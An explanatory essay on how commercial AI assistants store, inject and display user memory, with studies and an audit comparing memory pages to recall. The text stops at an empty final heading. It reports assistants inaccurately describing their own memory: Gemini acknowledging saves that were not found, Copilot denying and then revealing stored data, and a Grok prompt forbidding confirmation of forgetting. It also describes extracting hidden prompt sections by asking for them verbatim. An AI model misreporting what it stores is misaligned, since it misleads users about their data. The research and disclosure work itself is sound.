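# Commercial pressure to hide how AI assistants remember their users

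## What an assistant's memory is and what hiding it would mean

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft) and Claude (Anthropic). Replika is a similar app that offers companionship more than help with work. All five can keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. This information is the assistant's memory. For example, someone who mentions a gluten allergy in March may get gluten-free restaurant suggestions in June without mentioning it again. Memory is on in all five unless the user opts out, according to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in commercial assistants.

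Users can often open a settings page and read some of what their assistant remembers. These pages do not show everything, and the reason is open to dispute. It may be commercial, since a company that depends on attention, subscriptions or advertising may do better if users cannot inspect what it keeps about them. Or full disclosure may be hard to engineer, hard to read, or unsafe. Choosing between these explanations requires some understanding of how memory works and a clear definition of "hide".

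### How the product supplies a memory the model lacks

The language model inside an assistant, the part that produces the text, retains nothing from one request to the next. *Conversation state*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, calls each request "independent and stateless" and gives a knock-knock joke as an example. When the user reaches "Orange", the developer's program has to send the model the two earlier lines as well, because the model has no copy of them. Chat apps resend the earlier messages without showing the user.

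A model's context window is everything it can refer to while it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text the model was trained on. The window's maximum size is measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's current flagship models take up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the estimate in Anthropic's tutorial for lay users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The user writes only part of what goes in. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not normally see, comes before the first message. Documents, search results and descriptions of tools may follow.

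Memory reaches the model by the same route. The product stores text about the user and puts some of it into the context window of a later conversation. In Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the app inserts the note before the user types anything. ChatGPT's first memory feature was simple, as the programmer Simon Willison found in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a February 2024 blog post. The system prompt described a tool named "bio", and whatever the model wrote to that tool appeared in its context in future conversations.

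An assistant can remember a user without any change to the model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, write that chatting almost never alters the underlying model. They add that what the application saves typically sits in storage that the company can search, much like a conventional customer database, and may carry the same legal duties of access, correction and deletion. If the notes are ordinary text in a database, a company cannot easily claim that they can no longer be separated from the model.

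Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall get worse as its context grows, so a product has good reason to give the model only some of its stored notes. Even a user who had read every note would not know which ones the model received in a given conversation.

### Saved, chat-history and synthesized memory

A saved memory is a separate written note about the user, and where the product offers a list, each note has its own line. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), gives the example of a parent who mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. The parent can read and delete the note whether they asked ChatGPT to remember the detail or it saved the detail unprompted.

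Chat-history memory draws on past conversations without listing what it takes from them as separate notes. OpenAI's help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The answer may reflect the earlier remark even though there is no entry about Thai food that the user can view.

With synthesized memory, a background process reads many conversations, writes a profile of the user, and keeps rewriting it. In an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of such a system, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. The user typed neither sentence. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) writes that such a record holds "less what you said than what a system decided you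 meant".

Products mix these kinds of memory, and chat-history memory can be hard to distinguish from synthesized memory because an application may handle "chat history" by keeping a running summary of it. The number of texts involved matters most to anyone trying to inspect memory. A saved memory is one note, shown to the user and given to the model in more or less the same words. Synthesized memory can involve two texts, a profile for the model and a shorter summary for the user, which the user can't directly compare.

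### What a user would have to find out

Researchers in human-data interaction, which studies how people deal with data about themselves, prefer the word "legible" to "transparent" because showing people more data does not always leave them better informed. The HDI Network's *What is Human-Data Interaction?* argues that a person shown all the data that companies collect about them would be overwhelmed, and needs it in a form they can understand. For an assistant's memory, legibility depends on the answers to five questions.

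A settings page shows part of what the product stores. But according to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, a user who can see a memory store at all sees its contents at one moment, and can't tell what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

An assistant's memory can include inferences as well as facts the user stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes two steps, in which the system extracts a fact that the user stated, then derives something that the user did not state. People may accept the first step and object to the second, so an interface ought to distinguish stated facts from inferences. Inferences can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a memory system that concludes the user no longer has the allergy. They point out that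 California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, just like the user's own statements.

Users may not be able to tell when an assistant has used its memory. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking for a pelican costume. The picture it returned included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. He had not asked for a sign, and ChatGPT connected it with his earlier chats only when he questioned it. Claude, by contrast, searched old conversations that year through tool calls that appeared on screen. Willison approved of this because users could see when and how it consulted those conversations. A product that shows when it uses its memory can still leave users unaware of much else about that memory.

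A note that helps an assistant choose a restaurant can also help train a model or target an advertisement. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, states that the company may use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if a certain setting is on. The company may also make limited use of context for safety in rare high-risk situations, even after a user turns memory off. Users could not learn about any of these uses by reading the notes.

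Deleting a saved memory may not remove the information, because the same fact may be stored in several places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a memory fully to delete the note, the chat where the information first came up, and any other source that contains it, such as a file or a connected app. A separate option, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references but leaves the source in place. Users will find it hard to tell this option from deletion, because in both cases the assistant stops bringing the subject up.

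I would be a mistake to roll the answers into one score for openness.

### Three senses of "hidden"

There are three possible reasons a user cannot get an answer to one of these questions. The company may be deliberately withholding information that exists in readable form. The information may be available but hard to find. Willison, for example, obtained a long profile of himself in plain English by pasting in a prompt that another user had circulated, which asked for all text under four specific headings. Very few people would think to do that. Or nobody may ever have built a readable form of the information.

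That last excuse is stronger for some designs than for others. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory techniques, distinguishes memory in text, graphs or databases from memory in a model's weights, caches or learned modules. A settings page cannot display a preference that exists only as a change in weights. If a product stores notes as text, the excuse fails for the notes themselves. It still partly holds for how the notes are used, since a product can store readable notes without recording which ones influenced a given sentence.

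Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) drew a similar distinction for algorithms in general. Its three forms of opacity are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning. Technical illiteracy differs from "hard to find", which depends on where a company put something. A company can change that much faster than it can train its users to understand the technology.

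None of these senses implies a particular motive. A company can bury a setting for commercial reasons, or decline to pay for a readable display because it expects no return, and it can deliberately withhold a health detail to spare a user whose screen other people can see. Motive is also hard to judge in the case of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its system prompt included an order never to confirm to users that it had changed or forgotten a memory, or would not save one. This looks like concealment, but Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, interprets it as a patch over a technical problem, the difficulty of making sure that an AI system has forgotten anything.

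Intent matters to the claim about commercial incentives, but the user may be at a disadvantage whatever the provider's motive. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a party with a far better record of a shared history has power over the other, whether or not it means to exploit that advantage. In one of their scenarios, a user contests a refused loan and the provider produces old conversations as evidence, but the user has no comparable record.

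### The incentive claim and how to test it

The incentive claim is that companies earn more when memory is hard to inspect, and that they design it that way for that reason. Either part could be true without the other. Hiding memory might be profitable, but engineers might keep it obscure for other reasons. A company might also hide memory because it mistakenly believes that doing so is profitable.

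Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, observes that language models are fairly interchangeable, so users can switch to whichever rival has the better one. An assistant that already knows them gives them a reason to stay. The data could also be useful to advertisers. These are reasons to collect information, but not by themselves reasons to conceal it. Companies in fact boast about memory. Gaertner quotes the head of Microsoft AI promising in 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are", and Joshi and Bogen, in *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, call the ability a big selling point. The claim that companies have an incentive to hide what assistants remember therefore also requires that showing it to users would hurt the company in some way, perhaps because people who read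 their profiles confide less or delete more.

Four predictions follow. The simplest is that assistants can recall more about their users than their memory pages show. A researcher can test this by giving a test account known facts, questioning the assistant, and comparing its answers with the page. If the page listed everything the assistant could recall, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for that product. A gap would be only weak evidence for it, because any summary leaves things out. The kind of information missing would be more revealing. A missing preference for bullet points would be no reason to suspect a motive. If the page regularly left out guesses about the user's spending or loneliness, the commercial explanation would become more likely, though tact could also explain some of those omissions.

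The claim also implies that the gap is widest where engagement or advertising pays most. A companion app or a free service with advertisements should show users less of what it remembers than a workplace product that employers buy by the seat. It would count against the claim if the gaps were equal, or if they were wider in the products with least to gain from long sessions. Ideally, the comparison would be between products from one company that share a memory system but earn revenue in different ways. Comparing different companies is much weaker evidence, since there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

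On this account, disclosure lowers revenue. A company could test this by showing the full profile to a random group of users and the usual summary to the rest, then comparing how often each group comes back and how much revenue it brings in. If the better-informed users came back as often and brought in as much, that would be strong evidence against the statement about money. Outsiders cannot run this experiment and must rely on laboratory studies and public figures. The result would not settle the statement about conduct, because designers act on what they expect to happen. Internal documents would be better evidence about conduct.

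Finally, if the claim is right, openness should improve mainly under pressure from regulators, courts, journalists or campaigners. A company that volunteered a fuller view of its memory without pressure from any of them would count against the claim. So would a company that opened its memory to inspection because customers would otherwise leave for a more open rival, since openness would then be profitable. Causes will often be hard to establish. In May 2025 Willison asked for memory confined to a single project, and in August OpenAI released exactly that. The dates don't show whether his complaint prompted the change or the feature was already in development.

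## How an assistant builds and uses a profile of its user

A passing remark can change an answer months later only if the product keeps it, writes it down, selects it for a later chat and puts it into the model's context window. Users can see only some of these steps. ChatGPT is the best case to follow in detail because OpenAI has rebuilt its memory twice since 2024, and outsiders have recovered text from both earlier versions. I use OpenAI's running example, a trip to Singapore in July, to illustrate all three versions.

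### Saved memories (2024)

OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and launched them that April. Suppose a user types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", an example OpenAI later used to illustrate the system. The message then goes through six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Could the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes a remark | The user's message | Text in the current chat | Yes |
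| The model keeps it or ignores it | The message and the chat so far | A call to the "bio" tool, or nothing | From September 2024, through a "Memory updated" notice |
| The product writes a note | The model's own wording of the remark | A dated line about the trip | Yes, in a list in settings |
| The product selects notes for a later chat | The list | Apparently the whole list | No, though there was little to see |
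| The product inserts them | The selected notes | A block of text ahead of the user's first message | No |
| The model answers | The notes and a new question | An answer suited to someone in Singapore | The answer, but not which note shaped it |

The model chose what to keep during the conversation. Its instructions, which Willison (2024) extracted by asking for them, were to write to the tool "whatever information you want to remember". According to OpenAI, the system "relied on strong cues". A user's request to remember something was a strong cue, but ChatGPT could also "pick up details itself", as OpenAI said at launch. OpenAI added the notice that a memory had changed after feedback from the first test.

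Notes like these go out of date. The line about July is still in the list in August, and nothing in the system revises it. In an example from OpenAI, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out "tonight that's still open". ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery. The user can at least open the list, find the line that caused the mistake and delete it.

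### The profile behind chat history (2025)

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations. Free users got a lighter version in June, which OpenAI said gave "short term continuity". The company told users that the feature relied on "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats" but did not explain how ChatGPT gathered them or what form they took.

Two outsiders found out by asking the model. This works because a model will often copy out text from its context window on request, even text that the product inserted. The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave the fullest account in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. He first asked for an outline of the system prompt with a count of the items under each heading, then asked for the sections one at a time. He found six that dealt with the user.

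| Heading | What it held |
|---|---|
| Model Set Context | The saved memories, with dates |
| Assistant Response Preferences | Assumptions about how the user likes answers (15 entries in his main account) |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Summaries of long-running subjects, often with a period such as "early 2024" (8 entries) |
| Helpful User Insights | Name, home city, occupation, publications (14 entries) |
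| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 of the latest chats, with a time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies |
| User Interaction Metadata | Subscription plan, age of the account, device, local hour, days active, models used (usually 17 items in the web app) |

Users could inspect and edit only the saved memories in the first section, because the other five sections had no page of their own. OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but the model composes its answer to an ordinary question, and the user can't tell what it left out. Willison instead used a borrowed prompt to ask for the sections "complete and verbatim".

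Willison was surprised by how detailed the result was. One entry under response preferences recorded that he "sometimes adopts a lighthearted or theatrical approach" but always expects practical content, and gave his request for a Russian-accented walrus as an example. Other entries covered his work on databases, his calculations of the carbon footprint of touring orchestras and his experiments with prickly pear syrup. Another described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". The metadata listed his average message length as 3,957, presumably in characters, and classed 25% of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad.

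The recovered text is a model's account of its own instructions, and some of it may be invented. Rehberger found that the model sometimes moved items from other sections into the list of saved memories, and once reported three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Willison's headings don't confirm Rehberger's, because Willison's prompt supplied them. But Rehberger found the same structure in two accounts, and Willison's text included details a model could hardly have guessed: the age of his account (237 weeks) and the build of the app he was running. OpenAI has also since confirmed that a background process was reading old chats and writing memories from them. The general design is therefore fairly well established, though any single line of the recovered text might be wrong.

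Under this system, a background process chose what to remember, instead of the choice being made during the conversation, and the user saw no notice. Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to search old conversations for relevant passages, but when he asked three times about one-off topics from about a year earlier, it failed to recall those conversations. It seems instead to have inserted the same summary at the start of every chat, regardless of topic.

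This meant the traveller no longer had to say "remember". If Rehberger's account is right, a question about what to pack for Singapore would have been included word for word in later chats until about forty newer conversations had displaced it. By then, the background process might have written a line about the trip. Any note saved in 2024 would also still have been in the list, and might have contradicted that line.

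Willison objected mainly to the loss of control. He usually decides exactly what goes into the context window, because that is how to get good results from a language model. With saved memories, he could read the notes and delete those that did not help. Now his jokes about dogs in pelican costumes might affect his programming work, and he could not remove them. The feature also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to work out where a photograph was taken. He realized that it could have used earlier chats to get his home town, and had to start again. Rehberger noted that results are also harder to reproduce, because two people with different chat histories may get different answers to the same prompt.

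Reading his profile slightly reassured Willison, who thought the process had shown "quite good taste" in what it kept. He found that he could turn the feature off or exclude individual chats by archiving them. Archiving may no longer work, because OpenAI now says that users who want ChatGPT to forget something must also remove it from their archived chats.

The metadata is the part most relevant to commercial motives. It included days active and subscription plan, which companies watch when they want to keep customers, and it was sent to the model without being shown to the user. But the same section also listed the user's screen size and whether dark mode was on. It looks more like account data passed along in bulk than a profile compiled for selling, and neither writer found an answer that depended on the usage figures.

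### Dreaming (2026)

In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the combination of notes and background summary with a system built on the background process alone. The company calls this process dreaming and now describes the 2025 feature as the first version of dreaming. OpenAI says it made the change because memories went stale, some were incorrect, and the old design did not scale to hundreds of millions of users over several years. It considered the new system practical to offer free users only after engineers cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth.

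ChatGPT can now draw on more sources to build a user's profile. Besides past chats, the possible sources OpenAI lists include files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the profile is now written in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of as a bulleted list. Users see this version on the memory summary page, but the model may receive different text.

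ChatGPT has become more selective about when it uses a user's history. According to OpenAI, it looks for context "when it is likely to improve a response" rather than for every response. It may also send that context outside the conversation, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a web search for a restaurant. The user does not see ChatGPT choose this context, although a list of sources sometimes appears under the answer.

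OpenAI illustrates the last step with two versions of a reply to a user who will be in Singapore for work in July and asks how to spend a few free days. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the Merlion, Chinatown, food stalls and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it plans a day around a bird park and a night safari, advises against Sentosa, and warns that the hotel must have strong air conditioning. It also recommends restaurants with proper tables "because you dislike cramped solo seating", and calls the user's need for cold air "unusually strict".

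The second answer is more useful to this traveller, and its reference to "known constraints" shows that it is using memory. But the user can't tell from it when they mentioned seating, or whether they mentioned it at all. OpenAI introduces the same traveller as preferring a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The dislike of cramped solo seating may come from another conversation, or the system may have inferred it.

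Once the trip is over, dreaming changes the memory to the past tense. The request for take-out now returns places near the user's home in California, starting with a burger restaurant that is open until 9:30. The user doesn't have to delete anything, but would learn of the change only by visiting the summary page.

The Decoder reports OpenAI's test scores for the three generations of ChatGPT's memory. The score for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with saved memories in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score on questions whose answers depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. In an OpenAI example that illustrates fact recall, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for "my" equipment. Without memory, ChatGPT replies with a general shopping list. With memory, it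 names the user's camera and housing, recommends a particular flash trigger, and points out that the trigger will not work with the user's other lights.

These are OpenAI's own tests, and they reward the model for using memory correctly when the question calls for it. The three abilities they measure don't include leaving memory out when it is irrelevant, which was Willison's complaint, or telling the user what the system has stored. The scores are still a good technical reason to stop relying on a list of notes. But they don't explain why users get a summary instead of the full text, since displaying the profile would not have lowered any of them.

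### Who writes the notes, and what they contain

Some of the best evidence about memory comes from people who gave researchers their ChatGPT data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), users can demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, and until recently a ChatGPT export included the messages the model wrote to save memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used exports from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of these people, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total. In the conversations that produced these entries, about one user message in eleven led to a memory.

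Their best-known finding is that ChatGPT wrote 96% of the entries without being asked. They searched the user's message just before each entry for words that signal a request, such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". They found such words for 84 entries, or 4%, and counted the rest as unrequested.

A keyword search can count requests that users never made and miss ones they did. For example, it would match "I went to the store" because of the word "store", but miss "I'm vegetarian, so no meat recipes from now on", although the speaker clearly wants ChatGPT to remember this. The paper's example trigger words are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The 96% is therefore the share of entries with no detected request, and some of those users will have been glad that ChatGPT saved the information.

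Zaman and Hoque (2026) addressed the point about language in a second study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They examined 7,051 memory logs from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for misspellings, they accepted any phrase at least 80% similar to one on their list. They chose that threshold after reading 200 messages, because a looser one caught questions like "do you remember the news?" and a stricter one missed obvious typing errors. The result was almost the same as in the first study, with 95.36% of entries showing no request.

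Garimella's blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a larger count of 12,112 memories, only 0.6% of which show any sign of a request. This is not a third independent sample, because it also covers 766 users and draws on the same donation project as Zaman and Hoque. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) describe that project in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, who donated 202,590 conversations. Zaman and Hoque give exactly those totals for their raw data. They grouped memories by conversation, which probably explains why they report fewer entries. The gap between 0.6% and 4.64% must come from method, since the people are the same. Garimella had a language model label the memories and described the work as a first pass that took a few hours.

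The chats come from two separate groups of donors, one mainly European and American and the other from four countries elsewhere. Both groups consist of people who do paid tasks or surveys online and were willing to share their chats, so neither represents all users. The two groups still gave similar percentages, and in both the model started most of the saved memories.

Only some of OpenAI's descriptions match this finding. On one help page, OpenAI still defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The main memory page adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context on its own. Someone who read only the first page would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT saves only what users ask it to. When Zaman and Hoque tried the product, the notice meant to announce a new memory did not always appear.

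Garimella classed about 65% of the memories the model saved as nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The rest included a student's database password and a full list of someone's psychiatric drugs with doses. For more than a quarter of users, the saved memories identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues, who had no say in what was saved.

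Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of entries and especially protected data, such as health or religion, in 7%. These figures are rough, because a language model applied the GDPR's definitions and human annotators agreed with it only 74% of the time on average. Their finding that 52% of entries had psychological content is easier to misread, because the category includes any reference to a mental state. The most common kind by far is a desire, which can be as ordinary as a preference. The category covers both an entry recording that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was and one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

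In 2024 OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asked. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 54% of participants (at least 35 people) had especially protected data in their ChatGPT memories, but only 25 participants had made any detected request to remember anything. At least ten people therefore had such data stored without a detected request, so the steering was incomplete at best.

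Zaman and Hoque give a much higher figure for health, 41% of entries, but it is hard to reconcile with their other results. They scored 82% of the same entries as carrying no risk, a score their instructions reserve for text with no personal health data or only general questions. A figure nearer 18% is safer. Their observation about wording is more interesting. When a user asks about a cough, the memory records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which turns a complaint that may last a week into a standing fact, as happened with the trip to Singapore.

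Most saved memories are faithful to what the user said, and the errors tend to be small steps beyond it. Dash and colleagues report that 84% are grounded in what users said, meaning that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap fell to 47% when each memory was compared with only the message that triggered it. A more informative test used a language model to judge whether each memory followed from the record. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that the model could not see. In a typical weak case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and the assistant saved "User likes Nirvana."

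The way people phrase a request may affect what an assistant can save about them. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 messages, a language model rated at least 94% of the rewritten versions as revealing less about the person. The test did not check whether ChatGPT would have stored less. This approach also means users would have to watch their wording while asking for help.

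These percentages describe only saved memories, not the 2025 profile or the memory that dreaming synthesizes. There is no reason to assume that a process that summarizes years of conversation makes the same choices or mistakes as a model recording one line at a time. Repeating the studies on the new system will be harder because, by September 2026, the list of saved memories was no longer the default and, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data export no longer contained memory entries.

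## What memory pages show and what they leave out

ChatGPT no longer shows its list of saved memories by default, so users who want to know what it remembers now open a page called the memory summary. The other large assistants also have memory pages. Users cannot tell whether any of these pages is complete, because they have nothing to compare it with. In the summer of 2026, Jarin and colleagues compared the pages of five assistants with what each assistant could recall.

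### What OpenAI says about its own summary

Users can correct the summary by typing into a box or highlighting a passage. They can also delete all of it and turn memory off, or go back to the older list. OpenAI says on its help page that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.

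OpenAI does not define "unsuitable," the word that matters most to the question of motive. It could cover a diagnosis that someone else might read on the user's screen, or a guess about the user that the company would rather not show. The user can't tell which kind is missing.

ChatGPT also displays a list called Sources under some answers. The list may point to a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. Users can open a source or mark it as relevant or not relevant. But OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". OpenAI also says that choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source.

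These statements are franker than what OpenAI told users in April 2025, when it extended memory to all past chats. It said then that users were still in control because they could turn the feature off, open a temporary chat or ask ChatGPT what it remembered. Users did control the feature as a whole, but to correct a single fact they first had to know that ChatGPT had it, and in 2025 no page showed anything beyond the saved memories. The 2026 summary shows users more than they could see before, but it also made it easier to notice what they still can't see. Caswell (2026) told Tom's Guide readers in the headline of *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI admits they can't see all of it.

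### What the other assistants offer

| Product | What the user can read | How the user can tell that memory is at work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, or the older list of saved memories | Sources under some answers |
| Gemini | Information the user chose to save | By asking whether it used past chats |
| Copilot | Remembered details, such as name, interests and goals | A notice from time to time that personalization is on |
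| Claude | A list of topics, each with its own text | Links back to earlier chats |
| Meta AI | A list of saved details | "Memory updated" when it saves a detail |
| Replika | A Memory tab with facts about the user, their pets and the people in their life | By asking what it knows |

Anthropic makes the strongest promise, stating in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* that the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. Claude stores information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects only if the user turns on a setting, and it never stores some details, such as immigration status. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete.

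The list is new. Until the summer of 2026, Claude kept a running summary of its user. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* explains how to view that summary, and Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* reports that editing by topic arrived later. The list gives users a clearer view, but it made deletion less convenient. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the summary too, whereas users now have to delete the memory entries made from it separately. Saved memories in ChatGPT work the same way and, according to Microsoft, so do those in the workplace version of Copilot.

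The company behind Replika openly says that the app's Memory tab lists only some memories. The rest belong to what the company calls a "deeper system", which works from patterns across all of the user's conversations. The company also advises users to delete memories "only when necessary", because Replika may then fail to recall certain details. The warning is fair, but it also discourages people from using one of the few controls they have.

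Gemini gives users the least to read about what it remembers. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can enter facts about their life, work or preferences. A separate feature draws on past conversations, and it reached free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Google has since renamed this feature "memory", according to its *Make the switch*. MemoryPlugin's *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, a blog post from a software vendor, directs users who want to see or delete what Gemini remembers to the on-off switches, the saved information and the old chats themselves. Users can therefore reread every conversation without learning what Gemini took from it.

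Meta AI announces each detail it saves, and tapping the announcement opens the full list. But Meta also personalizes answers with the user's age, gender and interests, which it bases partly on the ads and other content they look at across its products. Even a complete list of details saved from chats could therefore leave out much of what shapes an answer. Meta also warns that the assistant may refer to a deleted detail if the user has chatted about it recently. Meta's instructions for the assistant date from early 2026. Jarin and colleagues had to leave Meta AI out of their audit because it dropped long-term memory while they were working. El Khyat (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it* that Meta introduced what it calls active memory in October with its new Muse Wonder models.

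Personal and workplace accounts often have different default memory settings. Claude's memory is on by default for individuals but off for Team and Enterprise customers until an owner turns it on. OpenAI's newest memory is off by default for healthcare customers and regulated workspaces because OpenAI's agreements on health data do not cover the feature. These defaults only determine whether memory is on, so a workplace account's memory page may be no more complete than a personal account's.

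### Comparing the page with what the assistant recalls

In an audit published in November 2026, Jarin and colleagues invented two users and gave each a value for 83 attributes, from home address and favorite food to bankruptcy and criminal record. They chose rare but plausible values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. A language model then wrote about 13 conversations for each user, in which the user mentioned these facts while asking for ordinary help, such as a draft email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. A program typed the conversations into free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, including all the later questioning and a second set of conversations described below.

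Before comparing the memory page with what an assistant recalled, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the rest of the memory, so that the assistant could not look up the answer in an old conversation. They then read the memory page and asked, "What do you remember about me?" Finally, they asked whether the assistant remembered each attribute, such as date of birth or blood type, adding, "If yes, tell me exactly."

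ChatGPT's memory page contained 33 of the 83 attributes (39.8%), while the specific questions recovered 59 (71.1%). Drug use, for example, was missing from the page but appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

| Assistant | On the memory page | Named in reply to the general question | Recovered by specific questions | Gap between page and specific questions | Found by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
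| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 34.9 points | 33 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 31.3 points | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 30.1 points | 28 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 9.6 points | 49 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 0.0 points | 26 |
| Mean | 17.2 | 19 | 34.8 | 21.2 points | 40.6 |

(The audit reports percentages, and the counts here are those percentages of 83. Replika's last figure follows from the published mean.)

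The gap of "around 20% on average" reported in the abstract is 21.2 percentage points, calculated from all 83 planted attributes, including those the assistant never kept. It is therefore not the share of remembered attributes that the pages list or leave out. The five pages together listed 86 attributes, about half as many as the 174 recovered by the specific questions. That proportion varied widely by product. It was 56% for ChatGPT and 80% for Replika, while two pages listed nothing.

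Asking the assistants generally what they remembered was a poor check on their memory. ChatGPT named fewer attributes than its memory page listed, and Claude named five while its page listed 21. OpenAI said in 2025 that asking ChatGPT what it remembers was one way for users to stay in control, and its help page still suggests doing so. In this test, a user who relied on the answer would have learned fewer than half the facts that ChatGPT revealed in response to more specific questions.

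### Why the gaps differ so much

The gaps for Copilot and Gemini are large because their pages were blank, so everything they recalled counted. A second version of the experiment helps to explain the blank pages. The user pasted in a note or email that happened to contain words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot's page now listed 33 attributes. The page seems to show facts that Copilot treats as ones the user deliberately asked it to save, while other facts reach its memory by some route that the page does not cover.

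Gemini's page stayed blank even then. During these conversations, Gemini acknowledged saving the pasted facts 82.3% of the time, more often than any other assistant, but the three methods together later found only 37 of the 83. An assistant's statements about saving are therefore poor evidence of what it saved.

The results for Copilot are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of it. Microsoft tells users that "Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data." Copilot denied having the persona's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in reply to a more insistent prompt. In the version with pasted notes, it also began to store health and financial details. Elsewhere Microsoft says, more carefully, that it designed Copilot "not to personalize" on such subjects and filters past conversations for them. A filter that sometimes fails would fit both that wording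 and the results.

Claude's gap was zero mostly because it remembered much less rather than because its page showed more. The page listed 21 attributes, fewer than ChatGPT's or Replika's. The questions also recovered 21, but not the same 21. All methods together found 26, so Claude could recall five attributes that its page did not list. The same calculation gives 34 missing attributes for ChatGPT, 33 for Copilot, 28 for Gemini and 17 for Replika.

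Replika's results fit poorly with the incentive claim, which predicts that a companion app should hide more than an assistant people use for work. The gap between what Replika could recall and what it showed was 9.6 points, less than a third of ChatGPT's. Replika's gap rises to 20.5 points if everything that any method found is counted, and it was 28.9 points in the version with pasted notes. But Gemini and ChatGPT, which people use for all kinds of tasks, had wider gaps in all of these comparisons. The comparisons are between different companies, however. Jarin and colleagues used only free accounts, so they could not compare a free product with the version that the same company sells to employers.

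### What remains after deletion

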